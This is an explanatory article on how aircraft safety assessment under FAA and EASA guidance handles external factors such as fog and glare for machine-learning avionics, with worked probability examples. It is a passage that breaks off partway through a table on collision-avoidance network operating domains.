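# External environmental factors as failure conditions in the safety assessment of AI-based avionics

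## How aircraft safety assessment treats failures and the environment

During certification, an aircraft manufacturer carries out a safety assessment to work out how the aircraft's systems could fail, how bad each outcome would be and how often it may happen. The assessment covers brakes and hydraulics as well as avionics, the electronic systems that handle navigation, communication, displays and much of flight control. The method developed around two kinds of problem, broken parts and engineering mistakes. Machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing out its rules, makes a third kind more prominent. A camera-based system can misjudge where the runway is because fog obscures the image, even though the camera, processor and software all work as designed.

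The fog in that case is an external factor, which is anything outside the system that changes what the system receives or the effect of its output. Darkness, low sun, ice on the runway and an unusual manoeuvre by another aircraft are others. The fog causes the ML component to produce a wrong output. This component consists of the trained model, the processing before and after it, and the hardware that runs it.

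An ML component must pass the same safety assessment as any other equipment. The assessment is based on a long-standing rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, calls the fail-safe design concept. Designers must assume that any single part will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure does not cause a catastrophe. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current US guidance for large aeroplanes, designers kept adding functions whose loss could bring an aircraft down, and in 1982 the agency began to assign probabilities to system failures to judge whether complex systems had enough backup. The agency kept the single-failure rule and uses the probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) standardised the criteria for these assessments across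 the systems of large aeroplanes, including flight controls and powerplants.

### From functions to failure conditions

The procedure is in ARP4761A, a guideline that the engineering body SAE International published in December 2023. Manufacturers may use it to show compliance with both FAA and European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*).

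Analysts begin with the functions of the aircraft, such as slowing down on the ground. In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), they ask how each function could fail and how severe the result would be. In a preliminary safety assessment, they then trace which parts of the proposed architecture could cause each bad result and divide the requirements among the parts. They do this first for the aircraft and then for its individual systems. Once the design exists, they carry out a final assessment to check the finished systems and the whole aircraft against the requirements from the earlier steps. In practice, the order is looser, because the FAA wants the FHA early in the project and expects the applicant to update it as the design develops.

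In aircraft safety assessment, a failure is an occurrence after which a component, part or element no longer functions as intended. It can be a loss of function, where the system gives no usable output, or a malfunction, where it gives a wrong output, possibly without anyone noticing. A predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden wind changes ahead, may contain complicated software, but the FAA sums up its potential failures as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

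A failure condition is one level above a failure, and is a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and that one or more failures or errors caused or contributed to. When analysts assess it, they take into account the flight phase, adverse operating or environmental conditions, and outside events. For example, a dead camera is a failure, whereas an aircraft drifting off the runway centreline because a wrong position estimate went undetected is a failure condition.

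Under these definitions, a system can malfunction without a broken part, because the test is whether it performs its intended function. A model that reports the wrong position in fog has malfunctioned, even though it computed its output correctly from its stored parameters. In its instructions for the FHA, the FAA also says that analysts should consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors". This is probably the most useful clause in the circular for an ML component, because it brings a system in working order within the scope of the hazard assessment.

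### Severity sets the target

Each failure condition gets one of five severity classes. The class determines the quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition. It also determines the development assurance level (DAL), the rigour engineers must apply in development, which ranges from A for the most severe consequences to E. The probabilities in the table are the FAA's for large aeroplanes, and the levels follow ARP4754, the companion guideline on aircraft development.

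| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ | B |
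| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | A |

The last of these probabilities is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. "On the order of" allows a small margin because component failure rates are never exact. The FAA accepts a factor of two at the major level and a factor of three at the two strictest levels. The average is, in principle, the number of times the failure condition will occur in the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly.

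As an exception, the FAA applies the target per flight when a failure condition can arise only in certain flight phases. This matters a good deal for systems that work only during landing or taxiing. Otherwise, an applicant could make a landing function look very safe by spreading its risk over nine hours of cruise.

Safety assessment uses both a probability and a level of rigour because hardware and software fail differently. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas faults in conventional software are mistakes made during development. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the guidelines for software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid failure probability. They call for a disciplined process that finds and corrects mistakes, and safety objectives have so far applied to hardware only. Pai expects regulators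 to require both safety objectives and a disciplined process for an ML component. That would be a real change, since someone would have to quantify how often a piece of software gives the wrong answer.

### Fault trees and the final check

The preliminary assessment divides the target among the parts of the system, often with a fault tree. The analyst writes the failure condition at the top and works downwards, asking at each step what could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add up as long as they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply.

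In an example from the FAA's guidance, a catastrophe needs two failures, the first of which can lie hidden for many flights. If the probability that the hidden failure is present is 1 in 1,000, the second failure may occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and the combined probability just meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the second part is less reliable and fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the designer has to reduce the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 10,000. Analysts can work down the fault tree, dividing the target among individual failures, or work up it, combining known failure rates to see whether the design meets the target.

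Probabilities can be multiplied only if the causes are independent. Two computers on one power supply are not independent. A single event that defeats several supposedly independent channels is called a common cause. The FAA's examples include failed sensors that feed several systems, and events external to the system or to the aeroplane. Under the FAA's definition, any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

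In the final assessment, the applicant has to confirm with evidence that the hardware meets its probability targets and that the developers worked at the assigned level of rigour. The evidence can come from analysis, ground tests, simulator sessions and flight tests.

### Where the environment already comes in

Safety assessment has long accounted for weather and runway conditions, most familiarly as circumstances that make a failure worse. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) reproduces a worked example from the older edition of the guideline, ARP4761, for the function "decelerate aircraft on the ground". One column lists the functional failure conditions, including loss of all deceleration capability, reduced capability, inadvertent deceleration and asymmetrical deceleration. A separate column lists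 the environmental and emergency conditions: a wet or icy runway, the runway's length, tailwind or crosswind, an engine out, and loss of hydraulic or electrical power. An icy runway makes weak brakes more dangerous without causing the weakness, and the analyst has to consider it when choosing the severity class.

The FAA calls such circumstances intensifying factors and gives weather as an example. Analysts need to combine these factors only if they expect them to occur together. Applicants should usually assign a probability of 1 to a discrete condition that the aeroplane's design covers, such as flight in cloud or landing in the very low visibility of Category III operations. However, an appendix to the guidance lists lower probabilities that they may use for various conditions without further justification, and they may propose their own if they have statistically valid data.

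Safety assessment also treats the environment as a source of damaging events. The FAA calls these "external events", meaning occurrences whose origin is distinct from the aeroplane. Its examples include gusts, icing, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but the term excludes sabotage. ARP4761 provides a particular risk analysis for such threats. The analyst takes one threat, such as a bird strike, and looks for places in the aircraft where it would disable several systems that the fault trees treat as independent.

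Finally, the environment puts stress on equipment. US rules require safety-related equipment to function properly in the conditions the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. It must also tolerate conditions inside the aircraft, including vibration, heat from neighbouring boxes and unsteady electrical power. To help show that equipment meets these requirements, manufacturers commonly use the environmental tests in DO-160, a standard from the avionics body RTCA. The principle is that equipment should never have to work in conditions harsher than those in which it passed its laboratory tests.

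None of these arrangements covers fog in front of a camera. Fog causes no physical damage, so a particular risk analysis that looks only for damage will miss it. A DO-160 test can show that the camera keeps working under vibration and heat, but not whether a foggy image of a runway resembles the images the model was trained on. Fog also causes the failure itself, by changing the information in the input, whereas the ice in the braking example only aggravates a failure that has already happened for another reason.

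The gap is partial and predates machine learning. The FAA's list of external events includes the condition of communication, navigation and surveillance services, which reach the aircraft as information. Leong and colleagues found a clearer case when they re-examined the braking example with a checklist of causes. On a wet runway the tyres can hydroplane, and the automatic brakes' sensor may then fail to detect that the aircraft has touched down, even though every part is sound. The water therefore lengthens the stopping distance and can also cause the braking system to receive wrong information. An engineer can usually work out such a case from the physics when the sensor is conventional. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) stress in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that an ML component's behaviour depends more on data than on written instructions. Nobody can tell from the data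 which images will cause the component to make errors.

### Why a fixed model has a failure probability

A trained model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, even if that answer is wrong. Pai therefore calls such a model deterministic, while Delseny and colleagues describe machine-learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. The two descriptions are compatible if one separates learning from use. Chance plays a part during learning because the training examples are only a sample of the possible ones.

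That function will almost certainly be wrong for some inputs. Delseny and colleagues list the reasons that arise from the learning process. The family of functions that the engineers chose may not contain the true relation. The training set covers only part of the range of inputs the model will receive. The search for the best parameters may also stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The model therefore errs consistently on some set of inputs, and no one has a list of them.

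The randomness comes from the world, which decides which input arrives next. Two terms help to describe that world. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system has to operate. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, with their ranges and where possible their frequencies, in which the ML component has to perform. Pai treats the ODD as the description of the input space and writes the failure probability of the model as a sum over all inputs x in it:

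Pr(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) is wrong] × Pr(x)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and Pr(x) is the probability that this input occurs. The bracketed term equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) The result is the long-run frequency of wrong answers, which depends on both the model and its surroundings.

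Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that a model judges the aircraft's position from one image per landing, and that it meets only clear weather and fog. Fog occurs on 2% of landings. The model is wrong on 1 in 10,000 of the clear images, weighted by how often each occurs, and on 1 in 20 of the foggy ones. Then

Pr(failure) = 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000098 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 failures in 10,000 landings. Fog accounts for roughly nine tenths of them, although it is present on one landing in fifty. Now move the same aircraft to a region where fog occurs on 10% of landings. The failure probability rises to about 0.0051, more than four times as much, and no one has touched the model. Exposure, meaning how often or for how long an aircraft meets a given external factor, has done it alone.

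The result in this example also depends heavily on the rule for weather that the design covers. If the manufacturer wants approval to land in fog and the authority insists on assigning fog a probability of 1, the relevant figure rises from 0.0011 to the error rate in fog, 0.05, which is about 45 times higher. Pai's formula allows averaging over good weather, but an applicant cannot assume that a regulator will accept it.

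Adding a redundant camera with its own model and the same error rates helps less than one would hope, because fog can cause both cameras to fail together. If the two failed independently, both would be wrong on about 1.2 landings in a million (0.0011 squared). But even if their errors are independent within each weather condition, the probability that both fail is 0.98 × 0.0001² + 0.02 × 0.05², or about 50 in a million, which is about forty times as high. If the manufacturer cannot show that the two errors are independent, they count as one failure under the FAA's definition, and where the outcome would be catastrophic, a low probability does not make the design acceptable.

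Using the formula requires knowing Pr(x) and the error rates. But Pai's Pr(x) may be unknown, and engineers can only estimate or bound how often a model errs on inputs it has not yet seen. The formula defines what they need to estimate, but it does not provide a method for estimating it.

### Is fog itself a failure condition?

Practitioners disagree about whether to call environmental conditions failure conditions. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe the FHA worksheet for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. They write that analysts should consider functional failure conditions and also "external (environmental/emergency/abnormal) failure conditions". Read literally, this would make fog a failure condition of its own. Leong and colleagues lean in a similar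 direction when they recommend feeding hydroplaning back into the FHA as a potential hazard. By contrast, Mascia and colleagues, whose software proposes hazard scenarios from incident reports, write that operational context such as weather can inform the search for failure conditions "rather than constituting a failure condition itself".

The FAA's own wording has changed slightly. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft of the present circular, stated in a note to the definition of failure that errors and events may cause failures or influence their effects but are not themselves failures. "Event" then meant an occurrence from outside the aeroplane, such as icing. The final text of 2024 keeps the note for errors but drops "events", probably because it redefines "event" as any occurrence or condition that affects airplane safety, which includes failures. Outside occurrences move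 to a new entry, "external event", and the change seems unlikely to mean that they now count as failures. The definition of a failure condition still lists environmental conditions and external events among the things to account for. Paul and colleagues adopt nearly the same definition a few pages after their worksheet instructions, which suggests that "external failure conditions" is more a loose phrase than a competing view.

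The choice still affects the worksheet, where each row has fields for the function, the failure condition, the flight phase, the effect, the severity, the minimum DAL and the method of verification. If fog has its own row, several of these fields are hard to fill in. Fog is not the failure of any function, and its severity depends on which system it causes to make errors and on what the crew can still see or do. Its probability depends on the climate, which designers cannot change, and assigning a DAL to the weather makes no sense. The row does ensure, however, that fog is recorded and that someone has to write down how the team will verify that the aircraft copes with it.

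If fog is treated as a circumstance, the failure condition in the row is something like "undetected wrong steering during landing". Fog is listed beside it as a condition to consider when setting the severity, and again in the fault tree as a cause with an exposure and an error rate. Every field can then be filled in sensibly, and the designer can see that the error rate in fog, the chance of detecting a wrong output, and whether to allow landings in fog are all open to change.

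This usage is preferable because it agrees with the FAA's definition and separates the frequency of the weather from the frequency of the failure. Fog, glare and ice are external factors, a wrong output is a malfunction, and only the resulting condition of the aircraft and the people in or around it is a failure condition. However, this usage makes an oversight harder to spot. If an analyst never thinks of fog, the assessment will still have a row for wrong steering, with the right severity and a fault tree that looks complete, but the probability will be too low.

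## What European regulators ask about inputs outside the tested conditions

EASA has proposed that safety assessments separately examine what happens when an ML component receives inputs outside the conditions for which its developers prepared it. This step makes it harder for applicants to overlook an external factor such as fog. It appears in the second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024). Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems can decide and act by themselves, as long as the user can intervene in every decision.

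A regulator publishes a concept paper to prepare for rules that do not exist yet. In its paper, EASA lists objectives for applicants and "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting those objectives that the agency expects to accept. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. It already applies the first two issues of the paper to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an authority sets for a design when the existing rules do not cover it adequately.

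### A camera that looks for other aircraft

Camera-based traffic detection is a good test of the framework. In visual flight, pilots have to see other aircraft in time to avoid them. A traffic detection system uses cameras and a neural network to find those aircraft and point them out. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied the certification of neural networks, and their cases included visual landing guidance and traffic detection.

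EASA also expected that a certification project for camera-based traffic detection might finish early in 2026. That date has passed, but EASA (2026) mentions no approval in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. This is only weak evidence that the system remains uncertified, because the paper lists guidance and research, not products. It is safest to treat the system as a candidate for certification. Until a certificate appears, there are no approved limits to cite for glare, cloud, low contrast or terrain in the background, but one can work out what an applicant would have to determine for each condition.

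Applicants first need to settle the system's role. EASA wants them to assign the development assurance level (DAL) with the usual guidelines, down to the ML component. For now it will not accept ML components that contain items at DAL A or B, because operating experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives still lack a means of compliance. Applicants also may not lower the DAL of items inside the component, although ordinary practice sometimes permits this when independent parts back each other up.

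If a wrong output from the ML component is enough to cause a failure condition, that condition can be major at worst, with a quantitative safety objective of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A system that points out traffic to a pilot who keeps looking outside could plausibly stay within that limit, but one that steers around traffic with nobody watching probably could not. Research has reached a similar limit. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that ML can fit conventional development processes up to DAL C for selected applications, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

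EASA's general criterion is that the new technology should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. For traffic detection, the closest equivalent is probably a display that receives radio signals from other aircraft. It misses aircraft that don't transmit, but glare does not affect it. An applicant's system could therefore match the display's overall record and still do much worse in the glare of a sunny evening.

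### Choosing what to measure

The applicant next defines performance metrics for the ML component. Developers of neural networks do this anyway, but EASA adds that the metrics should allow an estimate of the component's reliability, including an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. Many common metrics would not meet this condition.

A natural metric for a traffic detector is the share of images in which it misses a visible aircraft. Missing the aircraft in one image does little harm if the system detects it in the next, a fraction of a second later. The pilot is in danger if the system misses the aircraft throughout the encounter, so the applicant has to convert the error rate per image into an error rate per encounter. EASA expects this conversion to account for the conventional software that processes the model's output, which can reduce the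 effect of the model's errors, for example by tracking objects from one image to the next.

External factors can invalidate the conversion from a miss rate per image to a miss rate per encounter. If the model misses an aircraft in one image out of five, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in ten successive images is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the other aircraft approaches from the direction of a low sun, the glare may hide it in all ten images, and tracking doesn't help. A system with a good average detection rate per image can therefore still fail to detect an aircraft throughout an encounter.

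### Inputs outside the ODD

EASA expects the component to reach its measured performance as long as its inputs stay inside the ODD. Inputs can leave the ODD because a sensor reaches its limits or fails, or because operating conditions shift. The applicant should analyse the effect of such inputs and mitigate it by one or more of three means. The first is monitoring that detects when an input is outside the ODD or outside the wider operational domain. The second is a function that lets the component deliver its intended behaviour even outside the ODD. The third is a function that keeps the aircraft safe when the whole system has left its operational domain. The system cannot do its job at all in that case, so EASA expects an alert and a procedure for the crew.

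This distinction makes sense for the traffic detector because the external factors are of different kinds. The table illustrates one reasonable way to sort them, but it is not an approved allocation.

| External factor | Effect on the image | Reasonable place | What the applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in view | Glare hides part of the sky | Inside the operational domain, outside the ODD for that part of the image | The system recognises the blinded area and tells the pilot, or another sensor covers it |
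| Cloud between the aircraft | The other aircraft is invisible | Outside the operational domain | An alert or a procedure stops the pilot from relying on the camera |
| Haze and low contrast | The aircraft barely differs from the sky | Inside the ODD down to a stated limit | The miss rate near that limit, measured separately |
| Terrain background | The aircraft appears among fields, roads or buildings | Inside the ODD | Miss rates for each kind of terrain in the regions of operation |

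Terrain and haze have to be inside the operational design domain (ODD) because pilots meet them constantly, and a detector that worked only against clear sky would be useless for finding aircraft below the horizon. Glare is a harder choice for the applicant. Including it raises the measured error rate, but excluding it means the system spends more time outside its ODD and depends more on detecting when that happens.

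EASA considers it relatively simple to check whether an input made up of a few numbers is within limits. An image is much harder to check because it contains a very large number of pixel values, none of which directly measures contrast or glare. For images, the agency points to the out-of-distribution discriminator, an idea from its 2020 study with Daedalean. This discriminator estimates whether an image resembles those for which developers prepared the model. An applicant also has to count the discriminator's errors.

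### Uncertainty, failure modes and probabilities

EASA then asks for a list of every source of uncertainty in the component's output, sorted into two classes. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or labeling mistakes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which arises when the training data do not adequately cover the ODD or when the ODD itself needs refining. Adding the right data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty always remains.

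Grainy images at dusk are a source of aleatory uncertainty, and a mountain region missing from the training set is a source of epistemic uncertainty. The applicant should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical, assess its effect on the whole system and include it conservatively in any probability estimate. Learning assurance, EASA's name for the disciplined process that governs data, training and verification, addresses epistemic uncertainty. This division resembles the existing one between hardware and software, but it leaves the least understood external factors out of the probability calculation. For example, a kind of glare that nobody has thought of is epistemic, so it adds nothing to the estimated failure probability until the learning assurance process finds it.

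The applicant should also define a taxonomy of the component's failure modes and say how each could be detected. For the traffic detector, these would include missing an aircraft, reporting it too late, placing it in the wrong part of the sky, reporting an aircraft that does not exist and giving no output. Among external factors, glare and haze mainly cause misses, while a terrain background can also cause false reports, because a distant vehicle or a bright roof may look like an aircraft. Too many false reports are also a safety problem, since pilots may stop paying attention to the real ones.

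If the assessment needs numbers, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur. EASA suggests starting from the in-sample error, which is the error on the data that developers used to build the model. They then estimate the generalisation gap, the amount by which the error on new data may exceed it:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + bound on the generalisation gap

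The out-of-sample error estimates performance in operation. If the bound on this error is too wide for the design to meet its target, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system architecture.

The method has two limitations that matter for external factors. The first, which EASA acknowledges, is that these errors are averages over all inputs. The average can be acceptable even if the miss rate is very high when facing the sun. EASA therefore also asks applicants to find the regions of the ODD where errors concentrate and to change the design or limit its use in response, which addresses glare better than the formula does.

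The second limitation is that standard bounds assume new inputs arrive with the same frequencies as the inputs in the data. If low sun occurs in 1% of the recorded encounters but 10% of those in service, the bound no longer applies to average performance in service, however many images were used to calculate it. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed such bounds in *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), the product of a two-year research project for EASA. They also warn that developers misunderstand the bounds, and that some measures based on the size of a model's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one of those measures to choose between two models could pick the one that generalises worse.

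EASA acknowledges in a footnote to the step on failure modes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. The agency asks applicants for a number but concedes that the profession has not agreed on how to obtain it.

The last step before approval is to check that the finished system meets the requirements, including those on independence. EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function to verify that the errors of the two copies are uncorrelated. Two forward-facing cameras would probably fail that test in low sun, while a camera and a radio receiver would be more likely to pass because few external factors disrupt both.

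### Checking the assumptions in service

EASA expects the safety assessment to continue after approval. It asks applicants to decide which data to record in service and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The data should reveal unfavourable trends before they cause an accident and show whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold. The agency suggests repeating the initial assessment with service data to check whether the system still meets its safety objectives. For aircraft equipment, it proposes building on the fixed-interval maintenance requirements that come out of the safety assessment.

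The operator of a traffic detector could record the sun's position, the visibility, the terrain below and every aircraft the detector reports. These records would quickly show whether the fleet flies in low sun more often than the applicant assumed. Missed aircraft are harder to count because the detector leaves no record of them. Someone would have to compare the recordings with an independent source, such as radar tracks or radio position reports. Even then, the count could omit aircraft that transmit nothing, which are often the ones a pilot would most want a camera to detect.

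### What has changed since 2024

EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit knowledge, and to Level 3 (EASA, 2026). At that level the user may be remote or absent during the operation. Inputs outside the ODD are then a more serious problem, because an alert is of little use when nobody is there to act on it.

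The steps on continuous assessment seem to have carried over into the proposed third issue. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) compares selected objectives in the second and third issues. The objectives on recording service data, setting thresholds, defining the ODD and confirming that it is appropriate all have counterparts under new labels. One change bears directly on external factors. The second issue treated warnings to the user about unsafe operating conditions as a matter of explainability. The proposed third issue divides this duty among several objectives, and judging by the labels, part of it seems to have moved into the safety and risk assessment. That would be sensible, since a fault tree can take credit for a warning only if the assessment covers how reliably the warning works.

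*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, describes two further changes, though it is a weaker source than the agency's own text. An applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level, within firm limits and never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Applicants could also use "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. Shadow operations matter more for external factors because they could show how often aircraft meet glare or haze before anyone depends on the system.

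EASA published its first proposal for binding rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The summary describes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets aims, such as maintaining the current level of safety, but gives no figure for acceptable exposure outside the ODD. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second issue of the concept paper, so the specifications probably require much the same analysis.

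AVweb reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. The proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation. The maker of a traffic detector therefore has no final AI rule to comply with yet and must agree its special conditions with EASA.

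Industry is writing the detailed method in a joint standard from the European standards body EUROCAE and SAE International. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives its title as a "process standard" for developing and certifying safety-related aeronautical products that implement AI, and dates its open consultation to 2025. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

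Public descriptions of the ED-324 draft deal mainly with development. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a W-shaped process. Engineers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware in the second. The standard builds on existing software and hardware guidelines, and its developers expect regulators to recognise it as a means of compliance. This suggests that aircraft-level safety assessment will still largely follow ARP4761A, and that ED-324 will supply evidence about the model. If so, the published standard will help applicants show that the training data cover the ODD, but it may not settle how to estimate the time spent outside the ODD.

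### The American position

The FAA has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024), which Christensen and colleagues group with EASA's concept paper as initial guidance. The roadmap is more of a plan than a list of objectives. In it, the FAA separates models that are fixed before approval from models that keep learning in service, and favours gradual introduction, starting where the risk is low. The FAA's most specific text on external factors is still its general guidance on system safety, with its usual probability of 1 for weather that the design covers. EASA asks for a conservative estimate and specifies less of the method. An applicant who wants approval from both authorities would be wise to calculate the miss rate for each important external factor as well as the average over all of them.

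### Estimating exposure with little data

EASA's framework is weakest where it tells applicants to analyse exposure outside the ODD without giving a method for estimating how often it will happen. An invented example for the traffic detector shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the aircraft has a potentially dangerous encounter once in 100 flight hours. To keep unannounced misses to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the system may miss at most one aircraft in 1,000 encounters. The probability of an unannounced miss in one encounter is

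P(miss) = (1 − q) × e_in + q × (1 − d) × e_out

Here q is the share of encounters outside the ODD, and d is the share of those the monitor recognises. The miss rates inside and outside the ODD are e_in and e_out. The formula leaves out the monitor's false alarms.

Let the detector miss 1 aircraft in 2,000 inside the ODD and half of them outside it, and let the monitor recognise 98% of the encounters outside. If 5% of encounters are outside, then

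P(miss) = 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.000475 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00098

which just meets the target. If the true share is 20%, the result is 0.0024, more than twice the limit. The pilot also loses the function more often, because the monitor now switches it off in about a fifth of encounters instead of a twentieth. That loss may be tolerable for an aid to a pilot who is looking outside anyway, but it needs its own row in the FHA.

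The share of encounters that are outside the ODD and unrecognised has to stay at about 1 in 1,000 to leave room for the errors inside the ODD. Showing this by direct measurement with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 encounters, even if observers recorded none of this kind, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one encounter per 100 hours, this means 300,000 flight hours. Someone would also have to establish independently, after each encounter, whether the conditions had been inside the ODD, because the monitor's own log omits the cases that the monitor failed to recognise.

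The applicant can estimate in advance how often named external factors will occur. The sun's position can be calculated from the date, time and place. Weather services keep long records of cloud and visibility, and flight tracks laid over a map show what terrain lies behind other aircraft. The applicant still has to weight these data by when encounters happen. Light aircraft fly more on fine weekends, so low sun may be more common, and heavy cloud less common, during encounters than across all flight hours.

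If even the records are poor, the applicant can assume the worst about exposure. Setting q to 1 for low sun means the applicant doesn't need to know how often it occurs, but the monitor in the example would then have to recognise 99.8% of the affected encounters instead of 98%. Alternatively, the applicant can restrict use of the system, for instance by telling pilots not to rely on it in a sector around the sun. Both options are usually worthwhile because they replace missing weather data with a demand on something the designer or operator controls.

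The applicant cannot make such a calculation for an external factor that nobody has listed. They cannot look up its frequency, assume the worst about it or write a limitation against it. Testing the ODD more thoroughly helps only in part. EASA already wants evidence that the ODD has no critical gaps in coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a demand for proof. Engineers could conceivably provide such proof for a collision-avoidance network that receives a handful of numbers, because they can divide its inputs into a grid and check every point, but they cannot do this for all possible images of the sky.

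The available tools for checking data are not enough to show that a data set is complete and representative. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties. They tried methods on small practice sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation data that included images of aircraft damage. The results were encouraging overall, but no method isolated even a subset of the factors, and all the methods needed rigorous expert analysis. Most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness.

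Engineers have never been able to list every threat to a conventional aircraft, and EASA notes that even the failure rates of ordinary components are often too imprecise for accurate estimates. But a neural network's weaknesses are harder to anticipate than a conventional sensor's, so exposure to unlisted threats deserves more caution than the rest of the calculation. At present, EASA's refusal to accept ML components at levels A and B is the main protection against these threats. It limits the harm if the estimate of exposure is wrong, though it does not make the estimate more accurate.

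## Listing the conditions for a collision-avoidance network

A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It is a good first case for listing external factors because its neural networks receive a few numbers instead of images, and fog and glare do not change those numbers. The relevant external factors are the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder, and how it moves.

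The newest generation of these systems, ACAS X, looks up its advice in tables calculated in advance. The tables need too much memory for current avionics hardware, so researchers have trained networks to reproduce them in less space. One such attempt is PYCASX, a research program that runs with a flight simulator. Its two ML components are VCAS, which gives vertical advice, and HCAS, which gives horizontal advice. The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly, so researchers have proposed a "safety net" of sparse lookup tables to correct their wrong answers.

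EASA requires an ODD for each ML component but does not prescribe how to write one. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure and try it on PYCASX.

### From intended use to ranges

The procedure starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, where and for what. PYCASX is a last resort against mid-air collisions for aeroplanes in European class C airspace. Every aircraft must carry ADS-B, a radio that broadcasts its position, speed and altitude from satellite navigation. Two aircraft at risk of colliding do not coordinate their manoeuvres. The pilot checks that the system's advice is safe before following it.

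The team turned this description into an operational domain by going through the airspace layer by layer, using a model adapted from the car industry. They then refined the values with existing standards. The table has 37 rows, each including or excluding a condition. The two aircraft account for 25 rows, and weather has a single row, which excludes all adverse conditions.

Next, the team broke the system down into functions and marked those the networks perform. The networks only choose the advice. GPS and ADS-B supply the data, and conventional software picks one piece of advice when there are several intruders.

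To define the ODDs, the team then checked whether each row matters to the network in question. VCAS depends on the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not on their absolute altitude. The limit on that difference follows from other rows. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, the gap changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest time the ODD covers. The distance limit for HCAS fits the same reasoning, since two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each together cover about 122,000 feet in a minute. The table shows the main entries.

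| Parameter | Operational domain | ODD of VCAS | ODD of HCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Aeroplane | Aeroplane | Aeroplane |
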